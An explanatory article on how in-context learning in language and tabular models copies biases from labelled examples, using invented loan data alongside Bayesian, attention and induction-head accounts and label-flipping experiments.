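# How in-context learning reproduces the biases in its example set

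## Learning from examples in the input, and the biases examples can carry

In-context learning is a way of getting predictions from a machine-learning model by placing labelled examples in its input, next to the case to predict. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. In ordinary supervised learning, an engineer fits a model to past cases, which changes the weights, and the finished model handles new cases without the old ones. With in-context learning, every request includes the past cases. If they record unequal treatment of two groups, or hardly include one of them, the predictions can reproduce that bias, even though nobody trained the model on those cases.

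Most of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt for GPT-3 typically had 10 to 100, about as many as would fit in its input. Brown and colleagues called the examples demonstrations; other authors say context set or, especially for tables, support set. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognizes one it met in pretraining. The difference matters for fairness because a model that only recognizes "loan approval" might give the same answer whatever the labels in the prompt.

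### One prompt with four past loans

Suppose a small lender pastes four old decisions and one new application into a language model. The figures are invented.

> Income 3,100 a month, loan of 9,000 over 36 months, group A. Decision: approved.
>
> Income 3,200 a month, loan of 9,000 over 36 months, group B. Decision: refused.
>
> Income 1,400 a month, loan of 12,000 over 48 months, group A. Decision: refused.
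>
> Income 3,400 a month, loan of 8,000 over 24 months, group B. Decision: refused.
>
> Income 3,300 a month, loan of 8,500 over 36 months, group B. Decision:

The prompt ends where the decision would go, and the model supplies a likely continuation. The prompt does not state the lender's rule, so any rule has to come from the four cases or from pretraining. Low income could explain the refusal in the third case, but not those in the second and fourth, where the applicants earned more than the one the lender approved. Group membership fits all three refusals, and a model that continues the pattern will refuse the new applicant.

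Group is the sensitive attribute here, meaning the characteristic used to compare treatment. Deleting it from the prompt may not help, because the model could still infer it from a proxy, such as a postcode column when most of group B lives in a few postcodes.

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) took loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States and gave language models two, four, six or eight of them as examples. Researchers must first convert each record from a table row to text, a step they call serialization. The same applicant can be written as a JSON-style list of fields, a string such as "age is 32, sex is female", or a full English sentence.

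### Language models and table models

The second kind of model skips the text. A tabular foundation model is a transformer (the neural-network design behind language models too) pretrained on a great many tables, and it takes a whole labelled table as its support set. *Mitra* (2025) gives the definition in symbols. With $s$ labelled rows $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_s, y_s)$ and a new row $x_{\text{new}}$, the prediction is

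$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = f_\theta\big((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_s, y_s),\, x_{\text{new}}\big),$$

written here for one new row, though the model can handle many in the same pass. The weights $\theta$ are the same before and after, and the same for every customer. Everything specific to one bank or hospital enters through the rows. The saving on training has a price, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out: every prediction is a pass over the whole context, and the attention cost grows with the square of the number of rows.

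One current model makes each prediction by averaging past decisions in its last step. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model's classifier weights each labelled row by how well its internal representation matches that of the new row, then outputs the weighted average of the labels. If approved rows carry 70% of the weight, the raw prediction is a 70% chance of approval. This mechanism is specific to the design, and why good in-context learners copy their examples in general is a matter for theory.

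The two kinds of model also differ in how many examples they use. A language-model prompt in the loan tests held at most eight past cases. The first TabPFN handled about a thousand rows, and TabPFN-3 takes up to a million. Table models also predict better where data are plentiful. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes language models on serialized tables as promising but behind. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 classification methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 performed best on average with their weights fixed. Ioannidis (2026), in *TabBioMed*, found table models the strongest family across 94 biomedical datasets, although older tree-based methods stayed competitive and often did better when computing time was limited. In September 2026 SAP (2026), the business-software company that now owns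 Prior Labs, began selling TabPFN-3.5 to its customers.

Some products combine in-context learning with ordinary training, which changes the model's weights. According to *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the default version of Amazon's Mitra-v2 fine-tunes eight copies of the model on the customer's table before predicting. A bias in the table can then affect predictions through both the changed weights and the examples in the input.

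### How a support set goes wrong

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) give the example of two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she adds more pictures of women. Her colleague trains a model on human ratings of job candidates, and it rates women as less suitable than men. He also adds more data on women, but the model doesn't improve. More data helped the first engineer because her dataset had too few women, but the second engineer's ratings were skewed, and new ratings from the same source had the same skew.

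His problem is historical bias, meaning that the labels record unequal past treatment. Definitions of the term differ. Suresh and Guttag would classify the skewed ratings as measurement bias and reserve "historical bias" for data that accurately describe an unequal world. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a definition closer to the one needed for support sets, in which historical bias exists wherever a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic but in principle should not.

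It is hard to tell from a mortgage lender's records how much of the racial disparity in its decisions is unfair, and studies disagree. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. The researchers estimate that 0.74 to 1.3 million people were wrongly rejected between 2009 and 2015. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* and found much less room for discrimination. Observable risk explained most of the racial disparity in denials, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of that gap.

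Representation bias arises when group shares in the support set differ from those in the population served. ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, took about 45% of its images from the United States and 1% from China, and image classifiers trained on it did worse on some categories of pictures from under-represented countries. Suresh and Guttag argue that even a representative sample can contain too little data about a small group. This problem is acute in short prompts. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and a lender draws eight examples at random, about two in three prompts will include no one from that group ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$). Having few examples of a group can also produce chance correlations between group and outcome, which look much like historical bias in the data.

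Measurement bias occurs when a label is a poor proxy for what it is supposed to measure. For example, a model that treats arrests in police records as a measure of crime can give different labels to two people who committed the same offense if police watch one of them more closely. Prescriptions for pain medication are a similarly poor measure of pain.

Selection bias arises when the process that produced the records filtered them. Lenders learn who repays only among the people they lent to, so their labelled data give a partial picture of future applicants, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses 59,593 applications for small loans from the German lender Kreditech, which accepted 39,579 in the normal way and rejected 18,047. The remaining 1,967 applicants got a loan without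 any scoring, and their default rate was 1.7 times higher than that of the accepted applicants. A support set built from accepted loans alone would make lending look much safer than it is.

### Bias the model already had

A model can make biased predictions even when its examples are unbiased, because it also has a pretraining prior, which is what it would predict without any examples. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, call bias from pretraining intrinsic and bias from the examples extrinsic, and note that the two interact in practice.

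Zero-shot tests show the prior by itself. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gave language models simulated mortgage applications with a race label and no past cases, so any change in the recommended interest rate with the label must come from the model. Such priors vary. In tests by Azime and colleagues on the German loan data, FinMA-7B-full, a language model tuned for finance, showed a gap of 13 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates without examples. In another mortgage test, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant difference in approvals between applicants with typically White and typically Black names, though according to its title the model's internal workings were biased.

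Table models pretrained on synthetic data learn nothing from real loan officers or applicants, so their priors are instead general assumptions about how columns relate. Baesens and colleagues hope that such a prior may reduce reliance on "historically biased local patterns" in a bank's own data. This hope is reasonable, but their experiments concerned accuracy, scarce data and rare defaults, and did not test it.

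### Two groups with the same repayment rate

To illustrate the measures, suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 60 in each group would repay. Past officers approved 60% of group A and 20% of group B, and a model reproduces those decisions exactly.

The demographic parity gap, which some papers call statistical parity difference, is the difference between groups' rates of positive predictions. Here it is 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. This example uses a gap far larger than the residual mortgage gap of 1 to 2 points because a large gap is easier to follow through a calculation.

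The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, the share approved among people who would repay. The equalized odds gap also includes the difference in the false positive rate, the share approved among people who would default. Neither gap can be calculated from approval rates alone, because both depend on which applicants the officers approved.

| Whom the officers approved | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap, as a sum | Equalized odds gap, as a mean |
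|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at random within each group | 60% / 20% | 60% / 20% | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Only applicants who would repay | 100% / 33% | 0% / 0% | 67 | 67 | 33 |

The parity gap is 40 points in both rows, but the more skilful officers produce the larger equal opportunity gap because they approve every creditworthy applicant in group A and reject 40 of the 60 creditworthy applicants in group B. If the officers had chosen differently, the equal opportunity gap could be anywhere from 0 to 100 points. These gaps are measured against actual repayment. Biased test labels would hide the bias, because the model that copies the officers would show no equal opportunity gap when measured against their own decisions.

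The last two columns are there because papers use different formulas. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, add the two differences and multiply by 100, so random picking scores 80. Recasens and colleagues average them and leave the result as a fraction, 0.40. The papers also handle signs differently. Kenfack and his co-authors report absolute values, so their parity gap for this lender would be 40. Recasens and colleagues subtract the privileged group's rate from the other group's, which gives −0.40, so a negative number means the disadvantaged group fares worse. The loan tests by Azime and colleagues use the opposite convention, so a negative equal opportunity gap means bias against men, whom they treat as the non-protected group.

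A gap of zero also needs checking, because a model can reach it by giving everyone the same decision. Azime and colleagues included two dummy models, one that approves everybody and one that refuses everybody, and both scored 0.00 on parity and equal opportunity in all three countries. Several language models in their zero-shot tests behaved much the same way.

### What would have happened with other examples

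We can't tell what caused a gap between groups from the output alone. To find out whether biased examples contributed, we need to know whether the prediction would differ if the examples were unbiased and everything else stayed the same. If it would, the change across groups is bias propagation.

Recasens and colleagues, who studied language models that generate new table rows, offer a rough formula for thinking about this. The output is a mixture: a share $1-\alpha$ comes from the prior and a share $\alpha$ from the examples, after whatever the model does to them. Take $\alpha = 0.8$ for the invented lender, assume that the model passes the examples' rates on unchanged, and give it a prior that approves 55% of group A and 45% of group B. The prediction is then

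$$\text{A: } 0.2 \times 55 + 0.8 \times 60 = 59\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 \times 45 + 0.8 \times 20 = 25\%,$$

a gap of 34 points. Replace the support set with one in which officers approved 60% of both groups, and the gap falls to 2. The biased examples therefore caused 32 of the 34 points.

Comparing with a zero-shot prompt understates the examples' effect, because adding any examples, even fair ones, reduces the weight of the prior. The zero-shot gap is the prior's own 10 points, so this comparison attributes only 24 points to the examples. A real prompt's length and format can also shift the output, even when the examples are unbiased. For that reason, Recasens and colleagues built a reference prompt with the same number of examples, drawn from the model's own zero-shot output. This holds the format steady, but those examples carry the prior's bias, so the comparison measures distance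 from the prior rather than from equal treatment. In a separate set of experiments, they compared against prompts of real records into which they had injected no bias.

The fair version of the support set is hard for a real lender to obtain, because Group B's 80 refused applicants never received loans and there is no record of which of them would have repaid. An experimenter who starts with one set of examples and adds the bias by hand has both the fair and the biased versions.

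## Theory: why a good in-context learner copies its examples

Training rewards an in-context learner for predicting the next case's label. If the labels are loan officers' decisions, the best prediction for a new applicant is whatever those officers would have decided, even if that decision is unfair. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives an estimate of how much of a bias to expect in the predictions after a given number of examples.

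### Prediction by Bayes' rule

A Bayesian predictor starts with a set of possible rules and a probability for each, which together make up its prior. Examples raise the probability of the rules that fit them and lower the rest. The prediction is an average over all the rules, weighted by the updated probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)\, dt$$

Here $D$ is the support set, $x$ is the new case, $y$ is its label and $t$ is a possible rule. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution.

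In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to compute the posterior predictive distribution. Their program draws a rule from a chosen prior, generates a table from that rule and hides some of the labels. The network must predict the hidden labels from the other rows, and the process repeats with a new table. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true label. On average, this penalty is lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution. They called the design a prior-data fitted network, the "PFN" in TabPFN. On problems with a known exact answer, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from that answer.

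Nobody chooses a language model's prior in this way, but Xie, Liang and colleagues argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that ordinary text can have the same effect, because a document usually sticks to one hidden "concept". Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that has learned to infer the concept can do so again when a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie. They proved that the prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, under strong assumptions. The pretraining text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that generate sequences), the right concept must be among them, and the examples must distinguish it well enough from the others. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026)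 points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

On this account, a model can pick up a rule such as "refuse group B" only if pretraining gave that rule some probability, which seems likely for such a simple rule. The account also narrows a question that Brown and colleagues left open, whether models learn new tasks from examples or recognize old ones. Both can be the same calculation, differing only in how many rules the prior covers.

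### A prior worth 20 examples

The simplest case needs only counting. Suppose that a model's prior about a group is worth $n_0$ examples with mean $m$, so that it predicts as if it had already seen $n_0$ applicants from the group and a share $m$ of them had been approved. The support set then adds $k$ real applicants, of whom officers approved a share $p$. That makes $n_0 m + k p$ approvals among $n_0 + k$ applicants, and the predicted approval rate is

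$$\frac{n_0 m + k p}{n_0 + k}.$$

The prior is a Beta distribution with parameters $n_0 m$ and $n_0(1-m)$. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation as its benchmark for language models that predict coin flips.

The invented lender's officers approved 60% of group A and 20% of group B. If $n_0 = 20$ and $m = 0.5$ for each group, then with 20 examples per group the prediction is $(10 + 12)/40 = 0.55$ for group A and $(10 + 4)/40 = 0.35$ for group B.

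| Examples per group | Predicted rate, group A | Predicted rate, group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 20 |
| 80 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 2,000 | 0.599 | 0.203 | 39.6 |

The gap in the examples is always 40 points. When both groups have the same prior and the same number of examples, the predicted gap is 40 times $k/(n_0+k)$. This fraction is the propagation slope, which is how many points the output gap grows for each point of gap in the examples. It is also the share $\alpha$ in the mixture formula of Recasens and colleagues, so the earlier value of 0.8 corresponds to 80 examples per group and a prior worth 20 examples.

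More examples therefore mean more copying, and experiments that inject bias can test this by measuring the slope. A strong prior limits the copying. If the prior were worth 180 examples, 20 real ones per group would produce a gap of only 4 points. But the same prior would also make the model slower to learn a real difference between groups, because the formula treats biased and accurate labels the same way.

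*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits an in-context learner's error into two parts. The first is the distance between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, which shrinks with better pretraining. The second is the uncertainty that remains because the examples are few, which shrinks with more examples. Both parts measure error against the rule that generated the labels. If the labels are officers' past decisions and that rule includes the officers' bias, a model with zero error is exactly as biased as the officers.

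Representation bias can produce a gap even when every label is fair. Suppose officers approved 80% of each group, and the support set contains 80 people from group A and 5 from group B. The same prior gives predictions of 74% for A and 56% for B, because five examples are too few to move the prediction for B far from the prior's 50%.

So far the calculation has treated the groups as unrelated. A model might instead assign some initial probability to each of two rules, one with a single approval rate for everybody and one with a separate rate for each group. With the lender's 60% and 20% approval rates and the same Beta priors, 20 examples per group favour separate rates by about 4 to 1, and 80 per group favour them by about 23,000 to 1. If the model gave the two rules equal odds at the start, the predicted gap between the groups' approval rates would be 16 points with 20 examples per group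 and 32 with 80. If it started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a single rate, a lender who tested it with 20 examples per group would see almost no gap and think it was safe, but with 80 the gap would be about 31 points.

### How closely real models follow the formula

Small transformers can follow Bayes' rule very closely when trained for it. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested one on secret codes that each pair 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Each pair the model sees rules out one output for the remaining inputs, so the exact probabilities are easy to calculate. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such codes and the training set had only 100,000 sequences, so the model couldn't have memorized them. Its probabilities differed from the exact ones by less than 3 percentage points on average. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close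 match for a transformer pretrained on a family of statistical estimation problems.

General-purpose language models are less exact. All the models that Gupta and colleagues tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Describing a biased coin in words hardly changed the predictions of the base models, which mostly still gave heads a probability of 60–80%. Models tuned to follow instructions did slightly better. Three example flips improved the predictions significantly, but even 100 did not make them fully accurate. If loan prompts work similarly, an instruction to ignore group membership may influence a model less than past decisions that depended on group membership. The coin results are weak evidence for this, since they don't show how training a model to treat people fairly would affect its loan decisions.

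Gupta and colleagues also found that the models gave older flips less weight. The predictions better matched a modified formula, in which each new flip multiplies the weight of the prior and all earlier flips by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. The total weight of the examples then can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, however many there are. With the fitted values of $\gamma$, this limit is about 8 flips for Llama-3.1-8B, 2 for its instruction-tuned version and 11 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In such models, adding examples would soon stop increasing the copying, and the last few cases in a prompt would matter most. But the sequences in this test switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, so recent flips were more informative. Older examples could lose less weight in a prompt of loan records.

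*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) is the main challenge to the Bayesian account. When the order of the cases carries no information, an exact Bayesian predictor gives the same answer in any order. It must also satisfy the martingale property, which means that if it makes up further cases and adds them to its own input, its prediction should stay the same on average, because invented cases contain no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. In their example, a drug company uses a language model to fill in the missing half of a 100-patient trial, and the forecast could depend on which patient the model fills in first. Similarly, a loan applicant's result could depend on the order of the lender's old files.

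Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much they reduce accuracy. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, applying a small correction against extreme probabilities. After 256 examples of a random yes-or-no outcome, the models' predictions were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse per prediction than the exact Bayesian answer. The predictions were also closer to that answer than to the raw frequency in the examples, especially when examples were few. This matters for bias because a model that repeated raw frequencies would have no prior ($n_0 = 0$) and would copy the lender's full 40-point gap from the start.

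Some of the violations are also short-lived. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. *Position* (2025) describes a similar pattern in prior-data fitted networks, with a slight violation in the first few steps. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to average predictions over many prompts, but a poor one to a single prompt with eight examples. Loan decisions are also harder to model than coin flips because words like "approved" already have a meaning learned in pretraining, which is one reason researchers test with flipped labels.

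### Attention as a weighted vote

Bayes' rule describes what a good learner outputs, but not how a transformer arrives at it. The most likely component is attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. For a new case, attention computes a score $s_i$ for each past case, which measures how well the two match, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the information it collects is the labels, the output is

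$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

This is a vote among past cases, with similar cases counting for more. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) notes that it resembles a kernel smoother, a much older statistical method that predicts by averaging nearby data points.

The lender has 200 past applicants, 100 from each group. If cases from the applicant's own group count three times as much as cases from the other group, the prediction is $(3 \times 20 + 60)/400 = 30\%$ for group B and 50% for group A, a gap of 20 points. If own-group cases count nine times as much, the predictions are 24% and 56%, a gap of 32 points. These gaps match those in the Bayesian example. If group has no effect on the weights, the prediction is 40% for everyone.

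A full model can still make different predictions for A and B when it gives every example equal weight. The transformer that Wakayama and Suzuki analysed first passes each example through a network that encodes its features and label together, then averages the results with equal weights. The average can therefore contain separate approval rates for A and B, and a later network can look up the one that applies to the new applicant.

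Attention weights are also hard to interpret in a language model with many layers. Gupta and colleagues compared how much attention Llama-3.1-8B gave to different stretches of coin flips with how good its estimates were, and found almost no correlation (0.02 and −0.03). The formula above describes the last step of TabPFN-3 fairly well, but in a language model, a past case with a large attention weight may not have had much influence on the decision.

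### Gradient descent on the examples

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights by a small step in the direction that reduces its error. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can do the equivalent of one such step on the examples in its input. The transformer's own weights stay fixed. What changes is a temporary linear model, with coefficients $W$, that exists only within the calculation. If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction after one step is

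$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. This is another weighted vote. The weight of each label is the dot product of the past case and the new one, which is large when their features point the same way.

In the lender example, this account can give the same predictions as the Bayesian one. Each applicant is described by a constant and a group code, +1 for A and −1 for B, with equal numbers in both groups. The starting coefficients predict 50% for everyone. One step with $\eta = 0.5$ moves each prediction halfway to the officers' approval rate for that group, which gives 55% for A and 35% for B. One step with $\eta = 0.8$ instead gives 58% and 26%. These are exactly the Bayesian predictions for 20 and 80 examples, with $\eta$ corresponding to $k/(n_0+k)$. Further steps bring the predictions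 closer to the officers' approval rates.

To check whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and his co-authors then trained a single simplified attention layer on random linear regression problems. Its error was identical to that of one gradient descent step, and its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. Models with more layers behaved like several steps of gradient descent with some improvements. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes later proofs supporting this result, and evidence that transformers can imitate ridge regression, which amounts to Bayesian prediction with a bell-shaped prior on the coefficients. In these simple cases, the Bayesian and gradient descent accounts describe the same calculation. The simplified layer leaves out the exponential weighting of real attention, and von Oswald and his co-authors expect their results to explain only a limited part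 of in-context learning.

### Induction heads and what happens without them

Each attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies a pair of heads that together complete repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the pair makes the model more likely to predict B next. One head marks every token (a word or piece of a word) with the identity of the token before it. The other, the induction head, attends to a token whose mark matches the current token and copies the marked token.

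Exact matching would be little use in a loan prompt, where every case ends with the same word, "Decision". The head would have to match applicants who are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that did something like this in a model with 13 billion parameters. They gave it lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines in the same category, and it often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. In a loan prompt, the same behaviour would copy the decisions that officers made about similar applicants.

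Researchers still dispute how much in-context learning depends on these heads. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small models, and in the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. For large models they had only correlations, such as the heads forming at the same point in training that in-context learning rises sharply. They also defined in-context learning broadly, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

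When researchers instead measure few-shot accuracy, another kind of head matters more. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Because some heads score highly as both, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads of each kind except those in the top 2% of the other. Removing the function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same in three more models on 19 tasks, while induction heads mattered more for the broader measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. A model could therefore reach a biased decision either by copying the labels of similar applicants or by forming a general representation of the task, such as "approve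 A, refuse B", and applying it.

Other experiments on copying have had mixed results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a sequence-learning task, but a model with 3 billion still did better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that deleting the strongest induction head damaged copying in small models, but deleting the MLP block in the same layer (the part that processes each token separately) did as much damage or more. In Pythia-70M, the drop was 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the block. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified induction heads that copy whole words by meaning. Disabling the heads that copy token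 by token made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Rewording the examples in a prompt may therefore do little to prevent copying.

These experiments used nonsense sequences, word puzzles, translation and similar tasks, and measured copying or accuracy rather than gaps between groups of people. They make it plausible that a transformer copies biased decisions by the same mechanism it uses to copy any other pattern, but they don't demonstrate it. A direct test would give a model examples of biased loan decisions, remove one kind of attention head, and check whether the gap between groups shrinks by more than the loss of accuracy would explain.

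### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Deleting the group column removes one feature from $x$ in the Bayesian formula. The prediction still depends on every remaining feature, so the best prediction of the officers' decisions will use any proxy for group among them.

Suppose that 90% of group A lives in one postcode and 90% of group B in another, and that officers looked only at group. They approved $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 20 = 56\%$ of applicants in the first postcode and 24% in the second. A model that never sees group but learns these two rates will approve 52.8% of group A and 27.2% of group B. Deleting the column reduces the gap from 40 points to 25.6. However, members of group A in the second postcode, whom the officers' bias did not harm, now have a predicted approval rate of 24%, down from 60%.

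A good learner can also combine several weak proxies. If a single column identifies group correctly 80% of the time, the learner reproduces 14 of the 40 points. With three such columns whose errors are independent, it reproduces 26 points, slightly more than with the postcode, although none of the three is as informative as the postcode. The weighted vote gives the same result, because past cases that match the new applicant on all three columns get more weight and mostly come from the same group.

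Deleting every column correlated with group would close the gap in this example. For a real lender, those columns may include income and employment history, which also help predict who will repay.

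## Tests with skewed, random and flipped labels

The direct way to test whether a model copies the labels in its examples is to change the labels and keep the texts the same. Any change in the predictions is then due to the labels. Researchers have run such tests since 2021, mostly on film reviews, news articles and similar texts. The tests can show how far a model follows labels that contradict the predictions it would otherwise make, which matters because historical bias reaches a prediction through labels. Except for some experiments that flipped labels in income and court records, they can't show harm to a group, because their data have no sensitive attribute.

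### The most common label and the latest one

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked for the label of another. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version, changing only the order of the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases. Majority-label bias makes the model more likely to predict the most frequent label in the prompt. Recency bias makes it more likely to predict labels that appear near the end, and could outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative review, nearly 90% of predictions were negative. Common-token bias comes from pretraining and makes the model more likely to predict answer words that are common in ordinary text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally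 frequent classes, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These preferences make the results of the earlier loan prompt harder to interpret. Three of its four past decisions were refusals, including the last. A model with majority-label or recency bias would refuse the fifth applicant whatever their group, so a refusal would be weak evidence that the model had picked up the officers' bias against group B.

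*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) attributes majority-label bias to attention giving too little total weight to labels with fewer examples. This is what we would expect if in-context learning works like a weighted vote among past cases.

Both preferences can still be extreme in small models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning on whether a short description fitted a dog or a cat. With eight examples and balanced labels, accuracy was 51–86%. When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy on dogs fell to 12% or less. Qwen3-8B got 42% of dogs right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were. One correct example raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers represented the right answer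 almost every time, and the last few layers replaced it with the label from the examples.

Liu considers some of this inconsistent with the Bayesian account. The collapse is consistent with it, because eight identical labels are good evidence for a task where the answer is always the same. Liu's main argument rests on a version with five nonsense words as labels. The models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". But a Bayesian predictor would do much the same if its prior included tasks with made-up answer words, so this result is weaker evidence against the Bayesian account than it looks.

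These preferences seem to be weaker in larger models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, found smaller majority-label and recency effects in larger and instruction-tuned versions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the order of information in a prompt matters a lot for models below 32 billion parameters and hardly at all for models that reason at length before answering, though it studied position in general rather than the labels of examples. Commercial products still show majority-label bias. In *BiasICL* (2025), the share of positive predictions on medical images rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. Later medical tests varied that share within patient groups.

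### Random labels did little, reversed labels did a lot

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) suggested that wrong labels hardly matter. The study tested six models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters, using two scoring methods with each, on up to 26 datasets with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did much better than with no examples. The example texts seemed to matter more, since replacing them with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Min and colleagues concluded that a model mainly learns from the examples which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer. If so, using a lender's past decisions as example labels would have little influence on the model's new decisions.

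In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, marking every positive review negative and every negative review positive. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the reversed examples should do worse than chance. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The largest models generally followed the reversed labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meaning of the words.

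The two findings are compatible because random labels, unlike reversed ones, give little net evidence against the labels' usual meaning. Suppose a model considers two rules, the usual meaning of "positive" and its reverse, and assumes that 10% of labels are mistakes under either rule. Each label that fits the usual meaning multiplies the odds in its favour by 9, and each label that contradicts it divides them by 9. Among 16 random labels for a two-way choice, about eight fit and eight don't, so they roughly cancel out and the odds stay close to where they started. Sixteen reversed labels all contradict the usual meaning, and under these assumptions four would be enough to overturn prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

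Real models need more than four, so each label must move them less than this. But the distinction matters for lending, because careless officers produce something like random labels, while biased officers make errors that all go in the same direction for the same group. In the invented lender's files, 60 people in group B would repay and officers approved only 20, so at least 40 of those 60 have the wrong label. We can infer little about how a model would respond to these errors from its tolerance of random ones.

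The experiments also used different models and numbers of examples. Min and colleagues used 16 examples in total, whereas Wei and colleagues used 16 per class. GPT-3 was the largest model in the random-label test, and it also failed to follow reversed labels in the later experiments, where its accuracy fell to chance but not below. There was a hint of the later result in the random-label paper, where GPT-J lost nearly 10% in classification when every label was wrong.

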